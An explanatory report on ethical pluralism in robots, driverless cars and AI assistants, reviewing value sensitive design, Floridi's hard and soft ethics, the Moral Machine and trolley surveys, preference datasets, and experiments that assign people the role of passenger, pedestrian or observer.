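# Ethical pluralism and value conflict between the users of a system and the other people it affects

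## The people a system affects and the values it is set to follow

Robots, vehicles, home devices and software assistants affect both their users and people nearby. A driverless car carries its passenger past pedestrians, and a voice assistant in a kitchen answers its owner but also picks up what a guest says. These people often disagree about how the machine should behave. Software engineers, roboticists, philosophers and economists have studied the consequences of this disagreement, particularly whether designers can permanently decide how a machine will treat people before anybody switches it on.

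In an invented case, an older man lives alone in a flat with a monitoring robot that his daughter pays for. The robot follows him between rooms with a camera and a microphone, and when its software detects a fall, it sends an alert and a short clip to her phone. It also records the care worker who helps him wash and dress on weekday mornings and the neighbours who stop at the door to talk, though nobody asked for their consent.

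### Users, bystanders and stakeholders

A direct user operates a system, gives it instructions or receives its service. The resident and the daughter, who reads the alerts, are both direct users. A bystander is someone the system affects who doesn't use it, such as the care worker or a neighbour. A stakeholder is anyone with something to gain or lose from how the system behaves. This includes users and bystanders, as well as the robot's manufacturer and the agency that employs the care worker, though neither appears on camera.

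Designers often use "indirect stakeholder" for what this report calls a "bystander". The term is part of value sensitive design, an approach that considers human values at every stage of designing a technology. Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, ask early on who the direct and indirect stakeholders are and how the design affects each class. The University of Washington's *Glossary* of the method's terms includes organisations, institutions and whole societies in both classes, as well as individuals.

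All these words name positions, and one person can hold several of them in a day. *Problem Domains in HRI*, part of a survey of human-robot interaction, takes a list of roles from the researcher Scholtz (supervisor, operator, mechanic, peer, bystander) and adds the "information consumer", who does not control the robot but uses what it transmits. The daughter is an information consumer on weekdays, but when she comes to lunch on Sunday the camera films her along with everyone else. The care worker briefly becomes a direct user when she tells the robot to ring the daughter. The resident's position is less clear than the word "user" suggests. If his daughter had the robot installed and he never quite agreed to it, the robot mainly serves her peace of mind, and his position is much like the neighbours'. So a finding that "users" want one thing and "bystanders" another is about positions, and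 may or may not reflect a difference between two kinds of people.

### What a configuration contains

Friedman and colleagues define a value broadly, as what a person or group considers important in life, and their examples include friendship, clean air and morning tea. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) lists concerns and values for social robots, drawn from 43 publications on care, education and the home, nearly all by researchers in North America and Western Europe. Several entries apply to the flat, and they conflict. The list treats access to the data a robot collects, for "users or others", as a form of empowerment, but it also includes the invasion of bystanders' privacy as a concern about consent. Both entries apply when the daughter opens a ten-second clip of the care worker at the bathroom door.

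An ethical configuration is the set of rules, priorities and thresholds by which a system chooses among actions that affect people. In the flat, a rule might be that the robot never enters the bathroom, and a priority might put fall detection above privacy when the two conflict. Thresholds are easy to overlook because they look like engineering details. If the robot sends an alert after thirty seconds without movement, help comes quickly after a stroke, but the daughter also gets a clip every time her father kneels to look for a slipper. If it waits ten minutes, he is left in peace more often, but help takes longer to reach him in an emergency.

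A machine can be configured to follow certain values without anyone having deliberately written that configuration. Friedman and colleagues describe video systems that show office workers which colleagues are at their desks. Some transmit a blurred picture and some a clear one, and that choice determines how far one worker's privacy gives way to the group's wish to know who is around. They also traced how two early web browsers handled cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. From 1995 to 1999 the browsers gained more options, but they still accepted every cookie by default. Most of a monitoring robot's effects on a neighbour on the landing will probably come from such defaults.

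### Four causes of disagreement

People in the flat can fall out over the robot for quite different reasons.

The people affected by a camera in a resident's flat may hold different values. His daughter thinks his safety matters more than his privacy, and his care worker thinks the reverse. Even if the two women rank privacy and safety alike, their interests may differ, because the daughter can use the clips to check the care she pays for, while the care worker could lose her job over one of them. People may also hold different beliefs about the facts. A neighbour keeps away because he thinks the manufacturer stores the recordings for years, whereas the resident thinks it deletes them every night. They may also interpret the situation differently. The resident sees the flat as his home, where he may film whom he likes, while the care worker sees it as her workplace, where an employer would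 have had to ask before filming.

The causes matter because they call for different remedies. A factual disagreement can be checked. Somebody can look up how long the manufacturer keeps recordings, and if the neighbour was wrong, the quarrel is over. People can bargain over a clash of interests; the daughter, for example, could promise in writing that no clip will ever reach the agency. Talking sometimes resolves different readings of a situation, although nobody can look up whether a place is a home or a workplace, and people may pick the reading that suits them. Only a conflict of values, in which people disagree about what is right or what matters more regardless of what they stand to gain, would remain after full information and a fair bargain.

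A rough way to tell conflicts of interests from conflicts of values is to imagine the people changing places. If the daughter would object to the camera as soon as it filmed her at her own job, her view of it depended in large part on her interests. The test is rough because a person who changes places also learns things and comes to sympathise with different people. The distinction is also less firm than the definitions suggest. Friedman and colleagues hold that values depend on the "interests and desires of human beings within a cultural milieu", and a definition broad enough to include morning tea also includes the care worker's wish to keep her job. The narrower sense of values is still useful here, because a survey that counts how many people object to a camera does not show that their values differ unless someone sorts the objections by cause.

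One person's wishes can also conflict. The resident does not want to lie on the kitchen floor until morning, but he also does not want anyone to watch him eat.

### Hard and soft ethics

The law has already decided some of these matters and left others open. In *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*, Floridi (2018) divided the ethics of digital technology by its relation to the law. Hard ethics is the moral reasoning that helps make, shape or change legislation. One of his examples is the moral case for Iceland's law requiring employers to prove that they pay women and men equally. Hard ethics can oppose existing law, so a person may have a duty to break it. Floridi calls this the Rosa Parks Principle, after the Black passenger who broke a segregation law by refusing to give up her seat on a bus.

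Soft ethics covers the same moral ground as hard ethics but asks what people ought to do over and above existing regulation, without breaking it, dodging it or campaigning to change it. An employer who pays staff more than the law requires is acting on soft ethics. In soft ethics, whatever people ought to do is also legal. Floridi pictures the space for soft ethics as a trapezoid open at the top, with feasibility as the base and legal compliance and human rights as the sides. He thinks it would be a mistake to rely on soft ethics in a country whose government disregards human rights, because soft ethics takes the law for granted and the law there is part of the problem.

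Software engineers have adopted the terms hard ethics and soft ethics but changed their meanings. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), by Autili, Memon and colleagues, uses hard ethics to mean the non-negotiable limits set by law, regulation and safety requirements, and soft ethics to mean the choices that remain within those limits. In its example of a drone that monitors the environment, aviation safety rules are hard ethics, while soft ethics covers how to balance data quality against the privacy of people below or disturbance to wildlife. *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (2024), a research roadmap by Autili, De Sanctis, Inverardi and Pelliccione, also equates hard ethics with legislation, but goes further by equating soft ethics with personal preferences.

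Engineers have changed the meaning of both of Floridi's terms. They use "hard ethics" to mean the law plus safety rules, whereas Floridi's hard ethics can criticise the law. They also treat soft ethics as what people prefer, which may differ from what people ought to do, the subject of Floridi's soft ethics. *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (Donati, Assadi and colleagues, 2024) quotes Floridi's definition, then sets out to record individuals' soft ethics from a questionnaire. One scenario asks whether the respondent would walk into a private park and steal fruit. If someone says yes and gives little weight to the law, the paper records a disposition to defy the law as part of that person's soft ethics. This cannot be soft ethics under Floridi's definition, because soft ethics begins only after compliance with the law.

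The difference matters for bystanders. Suppose the law where the flat stands allows a householder to film anyone indoors. Hard ethics in the engineers' sense is then satisfied, and if soft ethics amounts to the user's preferences, the resident's wish to film the care worker nearly decides whether she is filmed. In Floridi's sense, it is still an open question whether he should film her even though it is legal, and whether it should be legal. Autili and colleagues are more careful here than the roadmap, since they also want to count the preferences of people whom a system affects only indirectly. But their argument about configurations still takes the law as given, as the engineers do, and considers only disputes about the choices the law allows.

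### Fixed behaviour and a fixed procedure

"Fixed" can describe a machine's behaviour or its procedure for deciding. A machine with fixed behaviour takes the same action for everyone, so the robot would always film whoever is in the living room. A machine with a fixed procedure always decides in the same way, but the results may differ with the people and the context. The robot might, for instance, ask aloud for consent whenever somebody new comes in, keep its camera off unless everyone present agrees, and override a refusal only when its other sensors detect a fall. Under this procedure, it would keep its camera off if a care worker refused but leave it on if a neighbour didn't mind.

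The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because one can describe "film everyone" as a procedure that ignores all its inputs. The important difference is whether people's views and circumstances can change what the machine does. Abbo and colleagues list the requirement that a robot treat everyone equally. A designer could meet it by filming everybody or by putting the same request to everybody, but the care worker would notice the difference.

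### The claim about a single configuration

Autili and colleagues study self-adaptive systems, which are software systems that monitor their own situation and change how they operate while running. They argue that people's ethical expectations of these systems vary between individuals, groups, cultures and contexts, and change over time. People who interact with a system directly and people it affects indirectly may also have conflicting expectations. Most existing approaches, they say, build in ethical rules or a chosen ethical theory at the design stage, which presupposes that expectations are stable, similar and predictable. They conclude that it is unrealistic to assume that "a single, fixed ethical configuration can remain appropriate throughout the system ...".

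The argument is somewhat persuasive in the case of the flat. The daughter and her father could agree on every setting in January and find in March, when the care worker starts her visits, that they had chosen those settings for a household without her. Autili and colleagues call such conflicts latent because they surface only once the context changes. They add that the values at stake are often incommensurable, meaning that no common scale exists on which to trade them off. Here they draw on value pluralism, the philosophical view that several basic values exist and do not reduce to one.

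However, their paper is a position paper and doesn't test the claim. To support the sentence saying that expectations vary, they cite only an analysis by Pant, Hoda and colleagues of how AI practitioners see ethics, rather than evidence about the people a robot films. Even if people expect different things, that does not by itself show that different things are appropriate, since some of them may be misinformed, self-interested or wrong. The conclusion also depends on what "appropriate" means. If it means acceptable to everyone affected, widespread disagreement counts heavily against any single configuration. But if it means morally justified, a configuration could be appropriate even when many of the people affected object to it.

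Autili and colleagues still want designers to specify "ethical meta-requirements", which set out how a system gathers and updates people's preferences, detects conflicts and stays within the law. These requirements amount to a fixed procedure, or something close to one, so their argument counts mainly against fixed behaviour. It is harder to say whether it also counts against fixed procedures. Autili and colleagues concede that choosing who takes part and how the system represents each person is an ethical matter too, and the daughter might well reject a consent rule that lets a neighbour at the door switch off her father's fall detection.

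Settling all of these questions would take more than one kind of evidence. Surveys can show whether expectations vary, and experiments can test whether a person's role changes them. Drawing conclusions from those findings about what is appropriate requires philosophical argument. Whether any fixed procedure could combine conflicting views acceptably is partly a mathematical question.

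## Surveys of moral judgement across people and cultures

The largest survey of how people want a machine to treat others is the Moral Machine, an online game that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several other universities launched in June 2016. Players choose whom a driverless car should save when its brakes fail and it cannot save everyone. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions made by over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

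### The Moral Machine

Each screen showed two outcomes. The car killed one group of up to five characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. The 20 possible characters included a baby, an executive, a homeless person and a dog. In each session, visitors judged 13 dilemmas by clicking on the outcome they preferred.

The software varied nine factors. The groups could differ in species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. They could be passengers or pedestrians, the pedestrians could be crossing legally or illegally, and the car could reach either outcome by swerving or by staying on course. The researchers used conjoint analysis, which works out how much each feature matters from people's choices between bundles of features. The result for each factor is a difference in probability. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters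 than old ones, averaged over everything else in the scene. Since one group lives and the other dies, this means they spared the young in roughly three out of four choices.

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also weakly favoured pedestrians over passengers. The preference for the young conflicts with a 2017 proposal by Germany's ethics commission on automated driving that cars should not distinguish between people by personal features such as age.

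Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each into three clusters, based on the similarity of their nine scores. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern one contains Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, among others. The Southern cluster combines Latin America with France and some territories under French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, and the preference for sparing people of high status followed the same pattern. Southern respondents also had a weaker preference than the others for sparing humans over pets, and unusually strong preferences for sparing women and fit people. The preference for sparing pedestrians was about equally strong in all three clusters, as was the preference for sparing people who crossed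 legally.

These differences correlate with other characteristics of the countries. Respondents from individualistic cultures favoured the larger group more strongly. Those from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, and those from countries with more economic inequality treated rich and poor characters more unequally.

The clusters can exaggerate disagreement, however. The researchers standardised the scores before grouping the countries, so the clusters reflect how much each country differs from the others. Two countries can be far apart even when they share a preference and differ only in its strength. For example, respondents in nearly every country spared women more often than men. A car that followed each cluster's typical preferences would often do the same thing in all three.

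### Trolley problems in 42 countries

The same website also offered a "Classic" mode with three versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway vehicle is about to kill five people and someone can save them by sacrificing one other person. In Switch, a man can divert the vehicle onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, and they survive only because the one person's body stops the vehicle. In Footbridge, the man has to push a large person off a bridge to stop the vehicle.

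In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed 70,000 people's answers to three trolley problems. Respondents in every country accepted the sacrifice most often in Switch (country average 81%), less often in Loop (72%) and least often in Footbridge (51%).

Despite this common order, respondents' willingness to sacrifice one person varied a good deal between countries, especially in Footbridge. Americans were much more willing than Chinese or Japanese respondents. But the United States is at the high end of the Western countries, and China and Japan are at the low end of the Eastern ones, so earlier studies that compared only these countries may have overstated the gap between East and West.

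Awad and colleagues found that acceptance of sacrificing one person to save five was higher where people can easily leave old friends and find new ones (high relational mobility). The correlation was between 0.56 and 0.67, depending on the scenario. Other research suggests that people distrust those who would make this sacrifice, and the researchers suspect that being distrusted is more harmful where friends are hard to replace. They allow that this pressure might change what people believe or only what they are willing to say. If it changes only what they say, some of the variation between countries reflects how openly people answer.

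### Who answered

The participants in both studies were people who had heard of the website and chose to visit it, not a sample drawn by researchers. They could also share their results with friends. Of the about 20,000 visitors to the Classic mode who filled in a questionnaire about themselves, three quarters were men, three quarters were under 32 and 73% had been to college.

It is unclear which way this biases the comparison between countries. Young graduates who play games about driverless cars may resemble each other across borders more than they resemble older people in their own countries, in which case the studies understate national differences. But the website may also have attracted different sorts of people in different countries, which could create differences that don't exist between the populations. Awad and colleagues reply that their clusters match cultural groupings that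 other researchers had already established, and that reweighting the sample reassured them about its reliability. This is decent evidence that the pattern doesn't come from how people were recruited, but weaker evidence of how strongly a particular group, such as retired people in Indonesia, prefers to spare children. The researchers warn policymakers not to treat the data as definitive.

### Offering equal treatment

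A more damaging criticism is that the Moral Machine forced visitors to choose who dies, so nobody could answer that the car should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how people answer when they can say this. They recruited 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched the two populations. They randomly gave some participants two options (kill men to save women, or the reverse) and gave others a third as well, to treat the lives of both equally.

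When respondents had two options, 87.7% chose to save women, but when equal treatment was offered as a third option, 97.9% chose it. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to seven of the eight questions, the exception being whether to save more lives or fewer. In a further study of 993 Americans, 89.9% preferred to allow on the road a car whose decisions depend only on features of the situation, such as the number of lives, over one whose decisions also depend on who the people are.

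In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected that the wording made equal treatment sound kinder than it is, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. The same policy could also be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection and had run a version in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obey the law. Awad and colleagues point out that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

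They also presented unpublished data from the original website. After 13 dilemmas, visitors could adjust a slider for each factor, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the midpoint was the most common position for gender, fitness and status, but not for age, lawfulness or the number of lives.

| Factor | Forced choices on the website | Survey with an equal option | Sliders on the website |
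|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | Strong preference for more | Most save more | Strong preference for more |
| Age | Strong preference for the young | About 80% choose equal treatment | Strong preference for the young |
| Lawfulness | Clear preference for the lawful | Equal treatment most common, but 53.1% spare the lawful after rewording | Strong preference for the lawful |
| Gender | Weak preference for women | 97.9% choose equal treatment | Equal treatment most common |
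| Social status | Preference for high status | Equal treatment most common | Equal treatment most common |

The sliders could also bias the answers, because each one started at the website's estimate of that visitor's own preference. Someone who had just spared the young in most dilemmas had to drag the slider back to the middle to choose equal treatment, and may have stopped short. The researchers found the same pattern among people who had moved each slider, but the starting position could still have influenced them.

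The two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. Whichever way researchers ask, people want to save more lives, and few want a car to consider gender or status when they can say so. On age, a manufacturer that wanted to follow public opinion would adopt opposite policies depending on whether it relied on the Moral Machine or on Bigman and Gray. Awad and colleagues concede that people may not have a single settled preference about age.

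### Differences between countries and within them

The averages from the trolley study suggest that people within a country can disagree so much that designers could not meet most expectations with one setting per country. In a country where 51% of people would push the man off the bridge, opinion is split almost evenly.

Even when countries differ a lot, people within each country can disagree more, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 35% of people would push the man in half of all countries and 67% would in the other half, with equal numbers of people in each half. The overall average would be 51%. Nationality would explain only about a tenth of the variance in people's answers, and the rest would be between people in the same country. A single worldwide rule that followed the majority would match the views of 51% of people. A separate majority rule for each country would raise that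 to 66%, but would still overrule about a third of people.

National settings help only where the majorities in different countries disagree. In Switch, where the average is 81%, the majority in most countries probably gives the same answer. Most countries would then choose the same setting, and roughly a fifth of people would still object to it.

The Moral Machine paper reports that demographics are poor predictors of how people think self-driving cars should act in moral dilemmas. Nearly half a million visitors gave their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion, and none of these had a sizeable effect on any of the nine preferences or reversed the direction of one. This doesn't mean that individuals within a country agree, since two women of the same age, income and religion could still choose differently in every dilemma. Replacing one setting per country with one per age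 group or religion would therefore do little to resolve disagreement about the car, because the people who disagree are spread across all of these groups.

### What people want from AI assistants

Developers of language models, the software behind AI assistants, ask people a more ordinary question, which of several replies to a message they prefer, and use the answers to train the models. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues published PRISM, a dataset of such preferences from people in several countries. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a newer multi-country dataset, criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries and lacking diversity of values.

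*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, which partly fills the gap. About two thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English, including Italian, French, Portuguese and Hindi. The median participant completed 26 conversations, against 6 in PRISM. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people from the same country disagree about the same replies. When every participant judges different conversations, it is much harder to tell whether their judgements differ because of their values or because of the subjects discussed.

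Participants also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. One preferred a reply because it gave measured advice and recognised that children develop at their own pace. Such reasons can help researchers tell disagreements over values from disagreements over facts, which they cannot do from the choices alone.

*PLURAL* also covers training a separate add-on to a model for each country, which is close to the idea of one setting per country. It has about 18,000 rows of data each for India and Brazil. A model trained on all the Indian examples together will probably learn something like a typical Indian preference, which leaves out most of the disagreement among Indians.

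The Community Alignment data are also limited as evidence about conflicts between users and bystanders, because participants judged the replies as direct users. They talked to the assistant themselves, and their instructions invited them to raise something important to them, such as work, religion or family. If a man asks for advice about his sister, the dataset records which reply he preferred but not his sister's view of it.

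### Deceiving a patient and deceiving a child

People's expectations also change with the task. *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Chen, Surendran and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 100 adults and 22 ethics experts on when deception is acceptable in two situations. In one, an older adult is getting frustrated while learning to sort pills, and deceiving him might keep him practising. In the other, a child is losing a game of Connect Four, and an adult or a robot could play badly on purpose or let the child cheat.

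When the older adult and the child had each made a single mistake, the lay adults did not clearly distinguish between the two situations (p = 0.055, just short of statistical significance). When the older adult had sorted half of the pills wrongly and the child had lost five games in a row, the lay adults were significantly less willing to accept deception about the pill sorting, where a mistake can kill someone, than about the games.

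The experts' answers showed a similar pattern, but Chen and colleagues had asked them to apply formal theories, such as utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and the ethics of care, rather than give their own opinions. In the more serious cases, the experts' answers were significantly stricter about the pills than about the game under four of the five theories. The exception was social justice theory, but the test could easily have missed a real difference there, because there were only 22 experts and the researchers left out the many "uncertain" answers.

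The study gives reasonable evidence that context matters, since its statistical tests compare the pills with the game within each group. Nobody tested the groups against each other, so it gives almost no evidence that experts and lay people disagree. The result also counts against fixed behaviour more than against a fixed rule. A robot that always or never deceives would go against many of these answers, but a robot with a fixed rule that permits deception only when mistakes are harmless would fit them fairly well.

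### Asking the same person again

All of these surveys rely on the assumption that a person would give the same answer next week. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a question about kidney transplants. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and the number of people who depended on them. Participants made 60 of these choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared repeatedly, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise.

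People departed from their own usual answer 1% of the time or less on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but much more often on controversial pairs. Boerstler and colleagues put the rate for controversial pairs at around 10 to 18%, and the individual pairs that divided people most had rates of about 10 to 14%. These rates are substantial, since someone who tossed a coin would depart from their usual answer a little under half the time. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger of the two studies were consistent on all six pairs.

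People took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice, and they wavered most when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims, so carelessness does not seem to explain the inconsistency. People also change their answers to sacrificial dilemmas like the trolley problem. Boerstler and colleagues report that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that 8 to 20% of people changed their verdict on these.

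Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney study with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to the same question 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. The rate in the general population may be higher, because the researchers counted only people who completed at least three sessions and passed every attention check.

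This inconsistency makes people look more different from each other than they are. Boerstler and colleagues trained a statistical model on each person's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models of two different people made the same prediction for about 73% of pairs on average, while models of the same person in two different sessions did so for about 80%. For a simulated respondent who followed one rule perfectly, the figure was only about 89%, because 60 answers are too few to reveal the rule exactly. The comparison is a little uneven because the models of different people used all of their sessions, but it suggests that one person's judgements can differ between sessions nearly as much as the judgements of two different people.

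If a system asks people about their ethics once and stores the result, as the questionnaire of Donati and colleagues does, its record is least reliable on the hard cases, where it would be most useful. Updating the record helps only if the person has really changed their mind. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have got tired. A designer should update the record only in the first case, but cannot tell the two apart from the participants' choices alone.

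### From answers to conduct and justification

Surveys are good evidence of what people say they prefer and how widely their answers vary, but much weaker evidence of what people will do. In a 2020 reply to their critics, Awad and colleagues noted that nobody could yet observe what consumers would choose, so hypothetical questions were the only way to learn about preferences before self-driving cars reached the market. The Moral Machine's scenarios also removed the uncertainty of real driving by specifying who was a child, who was a doctor, and exactly who would die.

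A survey also cannot establish what is right. Bigman and Gray imagine that the website had made visitors choose between Black and white pedestrians. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but hardly anyone would conclude that cars should act on it. Awad and colleagues agree that public preferences need not be the main authority on ethical policy. They still think policymakers should know what those preferences are, because people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules offend them.

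Another important limitation of the Moral Machine for studying conflicts between users and bystanders is that its visitors judged each scene as outside observers. None of them was going to ride in the car or cross the road in front of it. A person who has bought the car and put her children in the back seat may answer differently.

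## Experiments that assign people the role of user or bystander

Researchers can test whether people's roles change their answers by assigning the roles at random. In a typical experiment, each participant is told to imagine being the passenger of a driverless car, a pedestrian in its path or an observer. The passenger is a direct user and the pedestrian is a bystander. With enough participants, the three groups hold much the same values on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the role has caused the difference.

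Assigning people at random to the role of passenger or pedestrian can show whether the role itself changes how much they care about pedestrians. Comparing actual passengers with pedestrians could not show this, because people who buy driverless cars may be richer or fonder of technology than people who walk, and may have cared less about pedestrians before they bought one.

These experiments don't quite prove that people answer out of self-interest. Someone who imagines standing in the road has more to lose from the car, but she may also start to think about what drivers owe pedestrians, which might not have occurred to her as a passenger. Self-interest is the most likely explanation when each group favours itself and the observers, who have nothing to lose, fall somewhere in between.

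### Judging a car and buying one

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports the best-known experiments on this conflict, six online studies of US residents in which no participant imagined being the pedestrian. The studies had 1,928 participants in total, according to *Driving on autopilot*, Science in the Classroom's annotated edition of the article.

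In the first study, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Only 67% expected cars to actually work this way. The second study, with 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. 23% approved of killing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians until it was about as high as in the first study.

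In the third study, 259 people imagined riding in a car alone, with a co-worker or with a relative. They judged the sacrifice less moral when a relative was in the car, but on average they still rated it above the midpoint of the scale. They also rated, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to buy two kinds of car. The median was 50 for a car that protects its passengers even if 10 or 20 pedestrians die. For a car that minimises deaths, it was 19 when people imagined that they and their relative would be the ones to die.

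In the fourth study, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms three times, to rate how moral each was, how comfortable they were with it in other people's cars, and how likely they were to buy it. An algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but only 33 for buying. This result comes closest to a conflict between users and bystanders, because other people's cars might run the respondent over.

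The last two studies were about the law. The 376 people in the fifth were more willing to legally require the sacrifice from algorithms than from human drivers, but average support stayed below the midpoint even when the sacrifice would save ten lives. In the sixth, with 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a car was 21 if the government required it to minimise deaths and 59 without that requirement. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a rule could cause more deaths by delaying a safer technology.

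In both purchase comparisons (19 against 50, and 21 against 59), the same people answered both questions, so neither comparison used random assignment. This keeps their values constant more strictly than random groups would, but people who see both questions can guess what the researchers are comparing and may exaggerate the contrast. The comparison between riding alone and riding with a relative looks more like one between separate groups, although the article's main text does not say how the researchers assigned people to them. The figure for regulated cars is hard to interpret because some people may have objected more to the government's involvement than to the car.

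Bonnefon and colleagues call the pattern a social dilemma. Most people agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, yet each is tempted to ride in a car that protects them. On this account, buyers and pedestrians hold roughly the same values, but those values conflict with each buyer's own interest.

### One life against one

*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) added the pedestrian's perspective. In the first of its seven studies, a car had to kill either its only passenger or a single pedestrian. The researchers recruited 807 people in the United States, randomly assigned each the role of passenger, pedestrian or observer and a time limit of 5 or 30 seconds, and analysed the answers of 609. Among those in the pedestrian role, 22.8% chose to sacrifice the pedestrian, compared with 32.4%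 of those in the passenger role and 30.7% of observers.

The role made only a small difference. About two thirds of the people who imagined sitting in the car still wanted it to sacrifice them. The difference between passengers and pedestrians was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and explained only about 1% of the variance in their answers. The time limit mattered more. People sacrificed the pedestrian in 21.5% of hurried decisions and 36.5% of slower ones.

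*Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) found a much larger effect. It reports four experiments in Germany with 325, 365, 312 and 388 people, randomly assigned to the same three roles. The test statistics imply that, with one life on each side, role accounted for roughly 8 to 20% of the variance in passengers' and pedestrians' answers. In the fourth experiment, most pedestrians and observers wanted the car to sacrifice the passenger, but most passengers did not. The effect may be larger partly because each person judged up to 16 scenes from the same position, with a reminder of the role under every picture, whereas Frank's online participants made a single decision.

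The size of the effect also depends on details unrelated to what people stand to lose. In another study by Frank and colleagues, with 302 people, the passenger sat either in the driver's seat or in the back. With the passenger in the driver's seat, the two roles answered almost alike, with 18.4% of passengers and 15.7% of pedestrians choosing to sacrifice the pedestrian. With the passenger in the back, the figures were 44.9% and 30.0%. The car drove itself in both cases, but the researchers suspect that people hold whoever sits in the driver's seat partly responsible, which would mean that some of the disagreement is about who is to blame.

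How badly the passenger would be hurt matters too. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) showed virtual reality crashes to 184 people, each randomly assigned the role of passenger, observer or pedestrian in one of two groups. In one scene, the car could either hit two pedestrians or drive off a cliff with its two occupants. Passengers were much less likely than pedestrians or observers to find driving off the cliff more acceptable. When the alternative to hitting pedestrians was hitting a parked van, nearly everyone in every role preferred hitting the van, presumably because the occupants might survive.

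The role changed people's judgements in only one of the six scenes, the cliff. Four of the other scenes set one group of pedestrians against another, and people did not reliably favour the group they were standing in. The study had only about 23 people in each of eight conditions, so it could have missed a moderate preference. Still, if people simply wanted to save themselves, they should have favoured their own group in those four scenes too.

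### More lives on one side

In their next studies, Frank and colleagues reversed the car's default path and then added a second passenger, first an adult and then a child. The table shows the percentage of people who chose to sacrifice the pedestrian.

| People at risk | Time to decide | Pedestrian role | Passenger role | Observer role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One passenger, one pedestrian (first study) | Short | 17.5 | 23.1 | 23.8 |
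| | Long | 28.7 | 42.2 | 38.1 |
| One passenger, one pedestrian (second study) | Short | 17.0 | 22.0 | 22.4 |
| | Long | 24.2 | 41.3 | 29.1 |
| Two adult passengers, one pedestrian | Short | 4.3 | 28.8 | 26.4 |
| | Long | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.2 |
| An adult and a child, one pedestrian | Short | 11.5 | 34.4 | 34.0 |
| | Long | 56.6 | 50.0 | 57.4 |

When people had to choose between one passenger and one pedestrian and had time to think, those in the passenger role were 13 to 17 percentage points more likely to sacrifice the pedestrian than those in the pedestrian role. With two passengers, people in the pedestrian role were more likely to sacrifice the pedestrian, and 60% of them chose to die for two adults. When the researchers pooled their six online studies, they found no significant difference between the roles among people who had time to think, possibly because the two opposite effects cancelled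 out.

These percentages are rough because the study with two adult passengers averaged about 48 people per cell. Frank and colleagues also excluded about a quarter of the participants in these studies for answering too slowly or too quickly for their condition, which may have left the groups less alike than random assignment had made them.

Their last study avoided part of this problem by having 128 people in a Danish laboratory each judge 28 dilemmas from all three positions. Those who had up to a minute per decision chose to sacrifice the pedestrians 43% of the time as pedestrians, 50% as observers and 58% as passengers. The number of lives had a larger effect than the role. Switching from the pedestrian's role to the passenger's multiplied the odds of sacrificing the pedestrians by 2.9, while having four passengers instead of one multiplied them by 4.6.

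Mayer and colleagues varied the numbers more widely, with one passenger facing one, two, five or ten pedestrians in two experiments, and one pedestrian facing the same numbers of passengers in the other two. As the larger group grew, people in every role became more willing to sacrifice the person who was alone, even when they imagined being that person. A car that always saved the larger group would therefore satisfy most passengers and most pedestrians when the numbers are very uneven, but this rule gives no answer when one passenger faces one pedestrian.

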